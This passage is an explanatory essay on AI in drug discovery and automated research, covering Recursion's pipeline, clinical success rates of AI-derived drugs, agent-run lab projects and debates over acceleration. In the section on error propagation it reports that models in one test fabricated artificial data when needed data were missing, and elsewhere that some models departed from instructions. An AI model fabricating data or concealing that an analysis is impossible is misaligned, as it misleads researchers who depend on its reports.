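The result is 1 if two treatments change the cells in the same way and −1 if their effects are opposite. Suppose each image is described by only two numbers, and switching off a disease gene gives (4, 3) while a compound gives (−3, −4). The similarity is −24/25, or −0.96, so the compound might reverse the effect of losing the gene. Comparing about 20,000 genes in this way gives 200 million pairs, most of which nobody has studied directly. In one comparison, cells lacking a gene called RBM39 looked like cells lacking CDK12, an established cancer target, which led Recursion to develop a drug against RBM39.

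Recursion has said that it can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week, counting each well as one, which takes over 1,400 plates. Each photograph of the cells records far more than the single number from an enzyme assay, and Recursion can reuse it for other diseases. But how healthy cells look in a plate may be a poor guide to a patient's health, and the map Recursion builds from the photographs can't show effects that depend on other tissues.

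In its early years, Recursion aimed to find treatments for 100 genetic diseases by 2025. REC-994, the drug most closely tied to the company's origins, came from a screen of about 2,100 known compounds on cells lacking a gene linked to cerebral cavernous malformation, a disease of leaky blood vessels in the brain. A Phase II trial with 62 patients found the drug safe and produced some evidence that it shrank the lesions, but longer follow-up did not confirm the shrinkage. Recursion dropped REC-994 in May 2025, along with drugs for a nerve tumor disorder and a gut infection.

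By then Recursion had merged with Exscientia, a British company that used AI to design molecules. The merger, completed in November 2024, gave Recursion, whose strength was biology, expertise in chemistry and three of the six drugs below. The status given for each drug comes mainly from Recursion (2026), the company's second-quarter report.

| Drug | Target | Origin | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
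| REC-4881 | MEK1/2 | Existing Takeda compound, new use found by image screen | Phase II; Phase III planned |
| REC-7735 | A mutant form of PI3Kα | Designed with AI | Cleared for Phase I/II |
| REC-1245 | RBM39 | Target found with the map | Phase I |
| REC-617 | CDK7 | Exscientia | Phase I |
| REC-3565 | MALT1 | Exscientia | Phase I |
| REC-4539 | LSD1 | Exscientia | Phase I data expected in late 2027 |

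REC-4881 is the most advanced. It treats familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited disease in which many growths, called polyps, form in the bowel and can become cancerous. Buntz (2025), in *Recursion’s AI-selected MEK drug cuts FAP polyp burden in small trial*, reports that the total burden of polyps in 12 patients had fallen by a median of 43% after three months, and by more 12 weeks after they stopped taking the drug. The trial had no placebo group, so Recursion has compared the results with patient registries. Griffith (2026), in *Recursion Secures FDA Alignment on Phase 3 Design for AI-Discovered FAP Drug*, reports that the company agreed with the FDA in November 2026 on the design of a Phase III trial, which should start in the second half of 2027.

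The map has also attracted partners. Recursion (2025) reported that they had paid or committed over $500 million by November 2025. In August 2026 Genentech chose a previously unexplored target from a map of human nerve cells for an early drug project, the first from that part of the collaboration. But Recursion had accumulated losses of $2.3 billion by June 2026, and none of its drugs had reached the market. It raised another $200 million in October, which should last into 2029, according to The Biotech Times' *Recursion raises $200m, reports FAP and cancer trial updates* (2026).

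### Success rates in trials

Each company has so few drugs that pooling many companies gives better evidence. Jayatunga and colleagues made the first pooled estimate in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024). They searched the pipelines of more than 100 AI-focused biotechnology companies and found 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015, according to the review *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*. The table shows their results alongside the IQVIA Institute's later comparison, as Roland describes it, and the older industry rates from Paul and colleagues' model.

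| Group | Phase I success | Phase II success |
|---|---|---|
| Jayatunga and colleagues, AI-discovered drugs | 21 of 24 (87.5%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| IQVIA, AI-enabled programs at small companies | 75% | On par with similar programs without AI |
| Paul and colleagues, large companies | 54% | 34% |

These figures give some support to commentators' frequent reading that AI helps in Phase I, but their conclusion that it doesn't help in Phase II is much less certain. The 95% confidence interval for 21 Phase I successes out of 24 runs from about 68% to 97%, which is above the older industry rate. Four Phase II successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 74%. IQVIA's result is consistent with the commentators' reading, but Roland says its group is also relatively small.

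It would make sense for AI-designed drugs to do better in Phase I than in Phase II. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational methods, explains that AI seems good at designing safe, well-behaved molecules, which is mainly what Phase I tests. But a better molecule for the wrong target will still fail in Phase II.

If Paul and colleagues' other rates held, raising Phase I success from 54% to 75% would cut the number of drugs entering trials per launch from 8.6 to 6.2. Companies would still need to test 4.6 drugs in Phase II per launch, because success rates from Phase II onward would be unchanged.

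Easier projects may explain part of the Phase I advantage. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, Bender and colleagues argue that most AI-derived programs address well-understood biology with chemistry that is less likely to cause safety problems. IQVIA's data fit the claim about biology, since the largest share of the programs in the data used AI to design a molecule, typically against a known target. Other companies had already worked on at least five of the six targets in Recursion's pipeline.

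Who compiled the figures matters too. According to Dimensions, Jayatunga and colleagues worked for the Boston Consulting Group, which advises drug companies on AI. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that much of their outcome data came from the companies themselves. A young company with one drug also has a strong reason to call Phase I a success and continue. IQVIA's analysis partly deals with this problem by checking that AI was involved and by comparing small companies with other small companies, but it can't rule out that the companies using AI also had better scientists or chose safer projects.

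### What counts as AI-derived

Jayatunga and colleagues defined AI-derived drugs broadly, including molecules designed with AI, existing drugs for which AI suggested a new use, vaccines, and compounds against targets that AI had found. AI's contribution to such a drug may therefore range from the initial idea to nearly all of the discovery work. The FDA doesn't record whether companies used AI to discover a drug (IntuitionLabs, *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026*, 2026), so every count depends on its compilers' rules for what to include.

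The definition largely decides whether an AI-derived drug has already succeeded in Phase III:

- Baricitinib was an existing arthritis drug when the British company BenevolentAI used its software to propose it for COVID-19 in February 2020. Large trials followed, and the FDA approved that use in 2022. AI supplied the idea, but the molecule was already on the market.
- Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from Takeda, blocks a protein called TYK2. Its original developers relied heavily on simulations of how molecules bind, alongside machine learning. Takeda reported in December 2025 that it had beaten placebo in two Phase III trials. An earlier article hosted by the Boston Consulting Group, *AI Drug Discovery*, counts selective TYK2 inhibitors as AI-derived, but someone who reserves the term for machine learning might not.
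- Ulotaront, a schizophrenia drug, came from a system that used machine learning to classify the behavior of mice. It failed two Phase III trials in 2023, in which patients on placebo also improved a great deal.

Regulators have not approved any drug for which AI supplied both the target and the molecule. The leading candidate is Insilico Medicine's rentosertib, for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. Insilico used software to identify a protein called TNIK as a target, and other software to generate molecules to block it.

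*A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the Phase IIa trial, in which 71 patients in China, about 18 per group, took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, but researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. Insilico Medicine reports that forced vital capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo.

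A gain is striking because the disease usually gets steadily worse, but chance could explain the difference of 118.7 millilitres between the highest dose and placebo, which has a margin of error of roughly 125. The 95% confidence intervals were wide, from 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres for the highest dose and from −116.1 to 75.6 for placebo. Some patients had liver problems. Insilico had announced and registered a Phase III trial by mid-2026, according to IntuitionLabs.

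Other AI-derived drugs have done worse. Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS did not get beyond an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). According to *AI in Drug Discovery*, a critical review, BenevolentAI's lead drug failed and Exscientia stopped a cancer program after seeing a competitor's data. Failures are normal in drug development, and these examples can't show whether AI-derived drugs fail more or less often than others.

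### Time saved before trials

The evidence for faster work before trials is stronger. Insilico took about 18 months from finding the target to choosing a compound for preclinical development, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. In Paul and colleagues' model, the same steps take four and a half years. Companies are more likely to publicize their fastest projects, so 18 months may not be typical.

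Recursion says it developed REC-7735 in 10 months, making 242 compounds after the first new hit. The speed is impressive, but the number of compounds is less so, since Hughes and colleagues describe hundreds as normal for such a project. The 10 months also don't include the time spent finding that hit, and others had already validated the target.

By Paul and colleagues' figures, saving three years would shorten the path from target to approval from about 13.5 years to 10.5, and investors would see returns sooner. But it wouldn't make the drug more likely to work. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* reports that Exscientia and its Japanese partner Sumitomo designed DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, in under a year, then stopped developing it after Phase I even though it had a good safety record.

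Much of the time it takes to develop a drug is spent outside the laboratory. Insilico chose rentosertib in early 2021 and took about five more years to reach Phase III. Software may shorten trials somewhat. Recursion reports that its AI-supported methods helped it enroll patients 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast as historical benchmarks. At that rate, a trial that normally takes 18 months to fill would fill roughly four to seven months sooner. But Phase III trials in pulmonary fibrosis usually treat each patient for a year, and faster enrollment doesn't shorten that.

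## AI agents that choose and interpret experiments

The algorithm in an ordinary self-driving lab chooses among options that people have listed. In the furnace example, it could pick a temperature but couldn't suggest a new ingredient. An AI agent can try to do more. It is a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text, connected to software that lets it search the literature, run code and send instructions to machines. If a ceramic kept coming out short of lithium, an agent might find a paper reporting that lithium evaporates in the furnace, propose covering the crucible, and write the instructions. It might also conclude that a different compound was more promising.

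*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* divides biomedical research into nine main tasks and classifies only one, carrying out the experiment, as physical. An agent can at least attempt the other eight. Three projects from 2026 show how much of this work agents did and how much people still did.

### GPT-5 and cell-free protein synthesis

In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo reported that GPT-5 had cut the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, a common laboratory process, by 40%. The process makes proteins without living cells, by mixing DNA with lysate (the contents of broken-up bacteria) and other ingredients such as salts and sugars. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes how GPT-5 designed plates with 78 different mixtures, each repeated four times. Software checked that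 the robots could make the mixtures. Ginkgo's machines then combined the ingredients, usually left them for 20 hours, and measured how much of a glowing test protein they had produced. GPT-5 analyzed the results and designed the next round.

Six rounds used 480 plates and about 29,500 mixtures. The whole project tested 36,000 mixtures in six months.

GPT-5 did some things that a standard search algorithm could not have done. In its notes on the first round, it recorded that repeats of the same mixture varied by more than 40%. Staff changed several of the stock solutions, and the typical variation fell to 17%. GPT-5 also proposed more than 20 new ingredients, several of which were in the best mixtures.

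Ginkgo's staff also did a good deal of the work. They wrote the robots' protocols, prepared the lysate and loaded the materials. After the third round, they improved the lysate, changed the DNA, and gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis software and a paper describing the best published mixture. Performance then jumped, but these changes were made together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. GPT-5 had already suggested some of the published mixture's key ingredients before it received the paper.

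That mixture, published by Olsen and colleagues, was also the benchmark for the 40% reduction. The amounts per litre below are calculated from the costs and yields that Smith and colleagues report.

| | Published mixture | GPT-5's cheapest mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Lysate and DNA, per litre | about $1,530 | about $1,200 |
| Other ingredients, per litre | about $140 | about $80 |
| Protein per litre | 2.39 g | 3.04 g |
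| Cost per gram of protein | $698 | $422 |

Most of the saving per litre came from using less lysate and DNA, but the standard protocol fixed the amounts of both, so GPT-5 did not choose them. With the published yield and the published spending on other ingredients, those smaller amounts alone would have cut the cost to about $560 per gram. GPT-5's recipes still matter in this calculation, because using less lysate and DNA would probably have lowered the yield if the rest of the mixture had stayed the same.

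The comparison has other weaknesses. Smith and colleagues took the benchmark's figures from the earlier paper, so differences between the two laboratories may explain part of the gap. They report no comparison with random mixtures or a conventional algorithm, so the project has no acceleration factor. They also tried one of the best mixtures on 12 other proteins, and only six appeared clearly in a standard test. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the result covers one protein and one production system, and that the work needed human oversight.

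### Eve's new research on yeast

In September 2026, Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden announced that an upgraded version of the robot scientist Eve had made new discoveries about baker's yeast. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) explains that Ross King's group added language models and automated reasoning to Eve, and gave it information about the yeast's genome and metabolism along with earlier studies. The system then identified questions, recommended experiments, evaluated the results and revised its conclusions.

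This gives Eve a much wider choice of questions than King's first robot, Adam, which looked for the genes behind a set of known reactions. People still chose yeast as the subject and supplied the background knowledge. King says scientists remain essential for setting priorities and interpreting the wider significance of results. Wik's announcement doesn't specify what the discoveries were, how many experiments they took, or whether the group compared Eve with human biologists or a simpler algorithm. The announcement is therefore evidence that the whole cycle can run, but not that it runs faster or better than the alternatives.

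### The search for a CRISPR-like system

The third project searched existing data instead of choosing laboratory experiments. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) reports that about 950 agents running Anthropic's Claude model searched DNA databases for 21 hours, or about 20,000 agent-hours. Anthropic said in September that the agents had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that scientists adapted to edit genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system does.

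Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Anthropic told the *New York Times* in September that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot see them. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

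These are separate disputes. If the Copenhagen team found the system first, Claude's agents could still have found it independently, and the agreement would suggest that the finding is real. But if people told the agents roughly where to look, the project is weaker evidence that agents can choose a good question. Either way, the search was very fast. Finding out what the enzymes do will require laboratory work, which more agents searching databases can't replace.

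### Other findings and announcements

Google's Co-Scientist, a group of agents that propose and criticize hypotheses, has some of the better experimental support. Scripps AI Enablement's *How autonomous AI scientists are evaluated* lists two of its results: drug candidates for a type of leukemia that worked on cells in a dish, and targets for treating fibrosis that researchers confirmed in organoids, small clusters of cells that imitate an organ. Laboratory tests also supported drugs that another system, Robin, proposed for an eye disease. These findings are still at the stage of promising hits. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the list of experimentally confirmed AI discoveries "remains short."

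According to Scientific American, the start-up Lila Sciences claims to have developed an experimental cancer therapy, which reprograms immune cells inside the body, for about 1% of what the leading effort spent. The magazine notes that this is a company case study and not an independently established benchmark. The Genesis Mission, a US government program for AI in science, includes a $47 million Ginkgo system at a national laboratory in Washington State. The system's opening in December 2025 shows that the government is investing in such laboratories, but it is not a scientific result.

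### Tests of the whole research cycle

Developers publicize their successes, so independent tests are a better guide to how often agents fail. A study posted on bioRxiv in January 2026 tested eight open-source frameworks, which are programs that organize language models into research agents. Northeastern University's *Northeastern students find that AI isn't the cure-all in drug discovery* explains that graduate students asked the frameworks to reproduce drug-discovery algorithms that people had developed. None completed the full research cycle. Over the academic year, the class tested frameworks including GPT Researcher and Agent Laboratory.

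The same group tried stronger systems in June. Gulluoglu, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Use of Advanced AI Frameworks on Real-Life Scientific Problems*, gave three problems to Claude Opus 4.8, ChatGPT-5.5 and Kosmos, a system built for autonomous research:

- Predicting which patients with inflammatory diseases will not respond to treatment. Kosmos missed important datasets, while Claude and ChatGPT proposed analyses but didn't download any data.
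- Extracting chemical structures from the drawings in scientific papers. The programs that the agents wrote found only about a fifth of the structures at best.
- Predicting properties of drug-like molecules from small datasets. Kosmos did better than the human experts on two of the three properties and about equally well on the other.

The agents did more useful work when people set the scope and prepared the data. However, the study was qualitative and had few runs, and some failures were due to the set-up. On the third problem, for example, Claude and ChatGPT lacked standard chemistry software.

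ARIA, a British research funding agency, tested whether agents could discover rules that they could not have read about. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes five simulated worlds, each with about five hidden rules unlike those on Earth. An agent had up to 24 hours to experiment with virtual instruments and submit a theory. GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world and all but one in a world of causal relationships. Gemini 3.5 Flash found every causal rule but only two of the chemistry rules. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics.

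GPT-5.5 therefore found at most about 18 of the 25 or so rules. This is good evidence that a language model can learn from experiments instead of just repeating its training data. The scoring was generous, though, because it took the best of three runs in each world and did not penalize false rules. A laboratory that acted on false rules would waste money.

In a second ARIA test, agents chose the proportions of 40 ingredients in a simulated material, using noisy measurements. They were penalized for every experiment after the first 15. Letting the agents write their own code, or keep notes on strategy between runs, helped surprisingly little. With code, Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average but used about 159 experiments per run, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4.

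Real instruments add problems that simulations leave out. Scripps AI Enablement describes a test of AI models on an atomic force microscope, which maps a surface with a very fine tip. Models that did well on materials science questions did not necessarily operate the microscope well, and some departed from their instructions.

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, May 2026) argues that such failures come from the way developers build the models. The models learn from published papers, which leave out much practical knowledge and most failed experiments. Developers also train them to give answers that people prefer, which tends to make the answers more conventional. When Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models from four providers for hypotheses in two scientific fields, the models converged on similar ideas. If models generally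 converge in this way, running a thousand agents may produce far fewer than a thousand different ideas.

The critique is less convincing when it says that better supporting software can't solve these problems, because the importance of the software seems to depend on the task. The critique cites a study in which the underlying model explained 41.4% of the variation in success and the supporting software only 1.5%. But Scripps AI Enablement describes a test of biomedical data analysis in which switching the software changed GPT-5.4's score by 13.5 points, more than the 3.8-point difference between two generations of Claude.

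The models in these tests also become outdated quickly. ARIA saw a large improvement over about six months, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer models since. But a small July test of somewhat later models found a similar pattern in AI research, which needs no physical laboratory. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. According to R&D World, the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with a further run on GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, and had six days and a $3,000 budget for using the models. They completed the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the graders rejected both of the agents' papers.

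### How an early error spreads

An agent that works through many steps uses the result of each one in the next. Mukherjee (2026), in *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake*, describes the risk in drug research, where a small error can affect which tools an agent uses, what evidence it considers and what it decides. If each step is correct with probability p and errors are independent, then

chance that all n steps are correct = pⁿ

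An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 20 steps without an error only 36% of the time. At 99% accuracy per step, it does so 82% of the time. Checking each step and correcting half the errors raises the 36% to 60%. Not every error ruins a conclusion, but errors accumulate, so an agent that does well on single questions can do badly on a long project. In one review of Kosmos's reports, scientists judged 79.4% of 102 statements to be accurate. At that rate, a conclusion that needed three such statements to be true would be correct only about half the time.

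Gulluoglu and colleagues give an example from the study of inflammatory diseases. Kosmos treated two datasets from one research group as independent, although they were nearly identical. A model trained on one would therefore seem to predict the other well, even if it had learned nothing that applied to new patients. The team's own analysis also counted these two datasets among its four groups of patients, so its results may be somewhat inflated too.

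ChatGPT made a different early mistake when it predicted how strongly molecules block a liver enzyme. It did not calculate the molecules' structural features, so it relied on other columns in the file, including irrelevant details of the experiments. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.78 with the measurements, suspiciously high for such a small dataset. After the team supplied cleaned data with the right features, the correlation fell to 0.26.

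An agent may also fabricate missing data. Gulluoglu and colleagues cite a test in which all seven models generated artificial data when the necessary data were missing, instead of reporting that the analysis was impossible.

Physical experiments can expose some of these errors. In the protein project, GPT-5 once converted units incorrectly, and every well on the plate received only two sugars from its ingredient list. The mistake was obvious because the wells produced no protein. The team later found serious design flaws in only two of the 480 plates. Errors that improve the score, like the duplicated dataset and the irrelevant columns, are more dangerous because an agent optimizing for a high score has no reason to question them.

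## Whether AI-directed automation differs in kind

A screening robot applies one test to every compound in a library. If the test poorly predicts what happens in patients, a faster robot helps little. An AI system might detect that the test is poor and propose a different one. People who expect AI to transform experimental science mostly base their case on this possibility, while skeptics expect the limits of earlier automation to remain.

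### The case for a difference

Dario Amodei, a biophysicist by training who heads the AI company Anthropic, predicts in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that sufficiently powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He concedes that mathematicians and computer scientists have worked on biology for 30 years without transforming it, and that many biologists expect the same of AI because better analysis can't make up for bad data. He replies that they are thinking of AI as a tool for analyzing data, while he means a "virtual biologist" that also designs experiments, directs robots or people to run them, and invents new ways of measuring things.

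New methods are central to Amodei's argument. He estimates that biology produces about one major discovery a year, often a technique for measuring or altering living things precisely, and that together these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. He thinks AI could raise that rate at least tenfold. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Some could also have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. And since most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, AI systems could pursue many at once.

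Andrew Beam, chief technology officer of the start-up Lila Sciences, similarly told Scientific American that most Nobel-level discoveries "are not throughput-limited; they are intelligence-limited." He said that most Nobel Prizes in biology rewarded people who connected separate parts of the field, and that brute force only produces a slightly better drug.

Both men run companies that would benefit if this were true, and the historical evidence has other explanations. Successful scientists attract money, equipment and good students, which also help them succeed again. It's easy to see in hindsight that an idea was available early, but the many equally plausible ideas that failed are forgotten. Scientists spent part of the 25-year delay with CRISPR on experiments to find out what it does in bacteria.

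The hepatitis C replicon better supports their view, because fast screening robots were of little use against that virus until virologists invented a valid test. An AI system that could invent such tests for other diseases would do something no screening robot has done. GPT-5 made a very small contribution of this kind when it noticed the noisy measurements in the protein project.

### The case against

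Jack Scannell told Lubroth that AI tools are very useful, but asked why they should raise the productivity of drug research when DNA sequencing, crystallography and genetically engineered animals did not. He thinks many parts of biology lack data rather than better algorithms, and that new data often come slowly. He also sees some AI companies repeating an old mistake by choosing the biological test that is easiest to automate, even if it predicts poorly, which he says will at best give them an accurate computer model of an irrelevant cell assay.

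Scannell thinks the effect of AI will also depend on how the drug industry reorganizes itself, and borrows an analogy from David Shaywitz, a physician who writes about the industry. American factories once ran on a large steam engine that drove the machines through belts. When electricity arrived, owners replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the belts, so productivity hardly changed. The large gains came over the next 20 or 30 years, as owners rebuilt factories around small motors at each workstation. Scannell suspects that many companies calling themselves "AI-native" are still at the stage of the single big motor. He says the course of such changes is very hard to predict, and doesn't forecast how long the drug industry will take. The analogy allows for a large improvement after a delay, so it is more about when AI will help than how much it can eventually do.

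A further objection is that AI learns fastest where it can check its answers easily. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik and colleagues (2026) point out that a computer can check a candidate answer in mathematics at negligible cost, often as soon as the AI produces it. Programs that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have therefore made progress on problems that had been open for decades. Biological tests, however, are slow and expensive, and each gives only part of the answer.

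Suppose a system needs 1,000 rounds of trial and error, each based on the last. If each round takes one minute, the system finishes in about 17 hours. It would take 11 years if each round took four days, as the robot scientist Adam's yeast experiments did, and 2,000 years if each round were a two-year patient trial. Running more experiments in parallel doesn't shorten these times, though a more intelligent system might need far fewer rounds. Amodei accepts a version of this limit and is very skeptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, because researchers have to repeat some experiments and building new equipment takes time.

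### Making candidates

AI has changed how researchers find molecules by helping them choose which compounds to test more precisely than they could with combinatorial chemistry. Santoro (2026), writing for ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, reports that the company Absci can design a working antibody after testing fewer than 100 designs, whereas older methods screened libraries of millions.

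But few drug projects now fail for lack of a molecule. Perspectives on Pharma's *Another CombinA(I)torial bubble in pharma?* compares the AI boom to combinatorial chemistry for this reason, though it acknowledges that AI produces more interesting structures. Shaywitz (2026) notes in *AI in Drug R&D* that public databases list over a million molecules known to act on a biological target, compared with thousands of marketed drugs.

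Shaywitz also describes an argument by Daphne Koller, founder of the AI drug company insitro, that the industry is designing better molecules, but often for the wrong targets. In 2024 about a quarter of all drug-target pairs in development involved just 37 targets, each with more than 50 drugs aimed at it. Another well-designed molecule for one of those targets is unlikely to add much.

### Running tests

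Self-driving labs already reduce the number of experiments a search needs, and AI agents may reduce it further. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* uses 20 published speed-ups to estimate that current AI could make laboratory work about twice as fast. It estimates that future systems could speed up laboratory work by up to 25 times and mental work, such as analyzing data and writing papers, by up to 100 times.

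The higher figures come from favorable cases. The speed-up of about 40 comes from comparing Liverpool's mobile robot with a chemist who spends half a day on each experiment, and much of that gain is due to ordinary automation. Seven of the eight senior researchers the study surveyed thought a 25-fold speed-up in carrying out experiments was too optimistic. One of them pointed out that drawing blood from 200 people simply takes a certain amount of time.

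McCarty, in *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei, explains why cell biology is slow even before animals or patients are involved. Human cells divide about once a day, and inserting new DNA into cells can take a week. Making DNA became about 200 times cheaper between 2000 and 2020, but the price has not fallen since. Mundane faults also cause delays, as when one London laboratory spent six months discovering that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket had ruined its experiments. McCarty thinks cheaper materials and faster basic methods would help biologists whether or not AI improves, and would supply the data needed to improve it.

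At this stage, AI seems to extend what earlier automation did. It should help most in chemistry and materials research, where a reaction may take minutes or hours, and least where researchers have to wait for an animal to age.

### Choosing a valid test

A difference in kind would matter most in predictive validity, where small gains can be worth more than enormous gains in throughput. Amodei hopes that AI will develop animal and cell models, or even simulations, that predict more accurately what happens in people. Scannell agrees that this is possible. He says "the best thing is quality plus quantity," and he is enthusiastic about companies that first work out which test captures the disease and then use AI to run it on a larger scale.

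An AI system can propose a better test quickly, but someone still has to show that the test is better. Shaywitz worked on biomarkers, measurable signs of disease or of a drug's effect, at the drug company Merck nearly two decades ago. He recalls that a team needed a great deal of evidence before stopping a project because of a biomarker, and that regulators needed far more before accepting one as the goal of a trial.

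Past results can shorten this work, as they did for the liver chips. AI could check new tests against old trial data on other side effects, and perhaps on diseases with both successful and failed drugs, but not on diseases that no drug has treated. AI might also make such tests cheaper to develop, which would help because competitors can copy them.

### Later steps

Amodei argues that better drugs would make trials faster, because trials are slow largely when a drug barely works. The statistics support him. For a standard trial comparing two groups, a common approximation is

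patients per group ≈ 16 ÷ d²

where d is the drug's effect measured in standard deviations of the outcome. A weak drug with an effect of 0.2 needs about 400 patients per group, while a strong one with an effect of 0.8 needs only 25. Amodei also cites the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators authorized in about nine months.

Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), replies that a drug's chance of success doesn't determine the length of its trial. Osteoporosis has an unusually good animal model. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause, and their response to a drug predicts the response in people. Osteoporosis drugs pass Phase III 84% of the time, compared with 58% for all diseases, yet only two are in late-stage development. Trials must run until enough patients break bones, so they typically follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for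 three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion.

This seriously weakens the case that better disease models alone will solve the problem. Trial costs may not be the whole explanation, since new osteoporosis drugs also have to compete with cheap generics. But Teslo cites other evidence that long trials discourage research. The FDA usually accepts early signs of benefit for blood cancers but does so only about half the time for solid tumors, and blood cancers attracted 112% more private research spending.

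One remedy is to measure something that changes sooner, such as bone density instead of fractures. AI could help find such measures, but Teslo says it took 12 years to get bone density through the regulatory process for osteoporosis trials. The main obstacles were data scattered among companies, poor funding and an opaque procedure. In materials, manufacturers face a comparable delay when they have to test how a part will age.

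### Speed and selection

Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, of which 5 come before human trials. *Accelerating Therapeutics for Opportunities in Medicine* puts the usual time before trials at about five and a half years, so this is a reasonable round figure. If AI makes those 5 years ten times faster, they shrink to six months:

total time = 5 ÷ 10 + 7 = 7.5 years

The whole process is then 12 ÷ 7.5 = 1.6 times as fast. Even if the first stage took no time, the speed-up would be only 1.7.

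*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* uses the same formula and gets a tenfold speed-up for a three-year laboratory project. The figure is higher mainly because only 3 of the project's 36 months (8%) are fixed, compared with 58% for the drug. To develop a drug ten times as fast, a company would have to finish everything, including trials, in 14 months.

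Shorter development also doesn't necessarily mean more drugs. A company that starts 20 projects a year and succeeds with one in 20 will eventually launch one drug a year, whether each takes 12 years or 7.5. Patients get each drug four and a half years sooner, but to launch more drugs each year, the company has to start more projects or succeed more often.

Better selection would raise the success rate. Suppose 100 candidates are ready for Phase II and 34 would pass, the rate in Paul and colleagues' model. A new laboratory test rejects half of the 66 that would fail and a tenth of the 34 that would pass. About 64 candidates then enter trials and 31 succeed, raising the success rate from 34% to 48%.

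If the company can still afford 100 trials, it can put 157 candidates through the new test and get 48 successes, 1.4 times as many as before. Cheap candidates help here because the company needs 57 more of them.

Bender and Cortés-Ciriano, in *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2021), compared such improvements across the stages of drug development and also found that clinical success rates matter more than speed or cost. In the OECD essay *AI in Drug Discovery*, Szalay draws on their work and says that reducing the failure rate by a fifth at every step would halve the cost of a project. With Paul and colleagues' pass rates, this would cut the number of projects started per launch from 24 to 11, but the number of Phase III trials only from 1.6 to 1.4. The saving would therefore depend on how much of the cost falls in the last stages.

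### When AlphaFold's path can be repeated

AlphaFold is the best evidence that AI can overcome a bottleneck that decades of automation had only reduced. Shaywitz gives three conditions for this kind of success: enough relevant observations, a clearly specified goal, and feedback that is fast, cheap and trustworthy. Protein structure met all three. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* points out that DeepMind had a large, standardized archive to learn from and knew exactly what the answer should look like. Scientists also already had ways to check the predictions. There is no "Cancer Data Bank" comparable to the protein archive.

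Building a comparable dataset of clinical trial results would be expensive. At $100,000 per structure, the roughly 170,000 protein structures used to train AlphaFold2 represent about $17 billion of laboratory work. Santoro puts the average Phase II trial at about $13 million, so the same number of tril results would cost about $2.2 trillion. The comparison is crude, because each trial provides data on many patients and an AI system might not need so many examples. But it shows why researchers can't simply repeat the process to predict which drugs work.

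Predicting how cells respond when a gene is switched off or a drug is added may be a more realistic goal. In *Building the Drug Discovery Engine of the Future with AI-Empowered Nodal Biology*, Greka (2026) considers this the key to finding drug targets faster. Existing datasets contain hundreds of millions of cells, but Koller warns that they cover relatively few cell types and few changes to them.

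Robots could probably produce enough data. Switching off each of 20,000 genes in 100 types of cell, and measuring the result at three times, would take six million experiments. At the pace Recursion reports, that would take under three weeks, although growing 100 types of cell reliably would be much harder than filling the plates. The more difficult problem is that the cells may not behave as they do in a patient. A nerve cell in a dish doesn't have Alzheimer's disease the way a patient does, whereas a protein usually has much the same shape in a crystal as in the body.

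AlphaFold's path therefore looks easiest to repeat for problems such as designing molecules, predicting some kinds of toxicity, and calculating simple properties of materials. Researchers could add to that list by collecting data specifically to train AI. Brad Ringeisen, who directs the Innovative Genomics Institute in California, told Scientific American that he wants to collect such data for human disease. He fears that tight budgets will instead lead researchers to train AI on whatever data already exist.

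### How forecasters use the precedents

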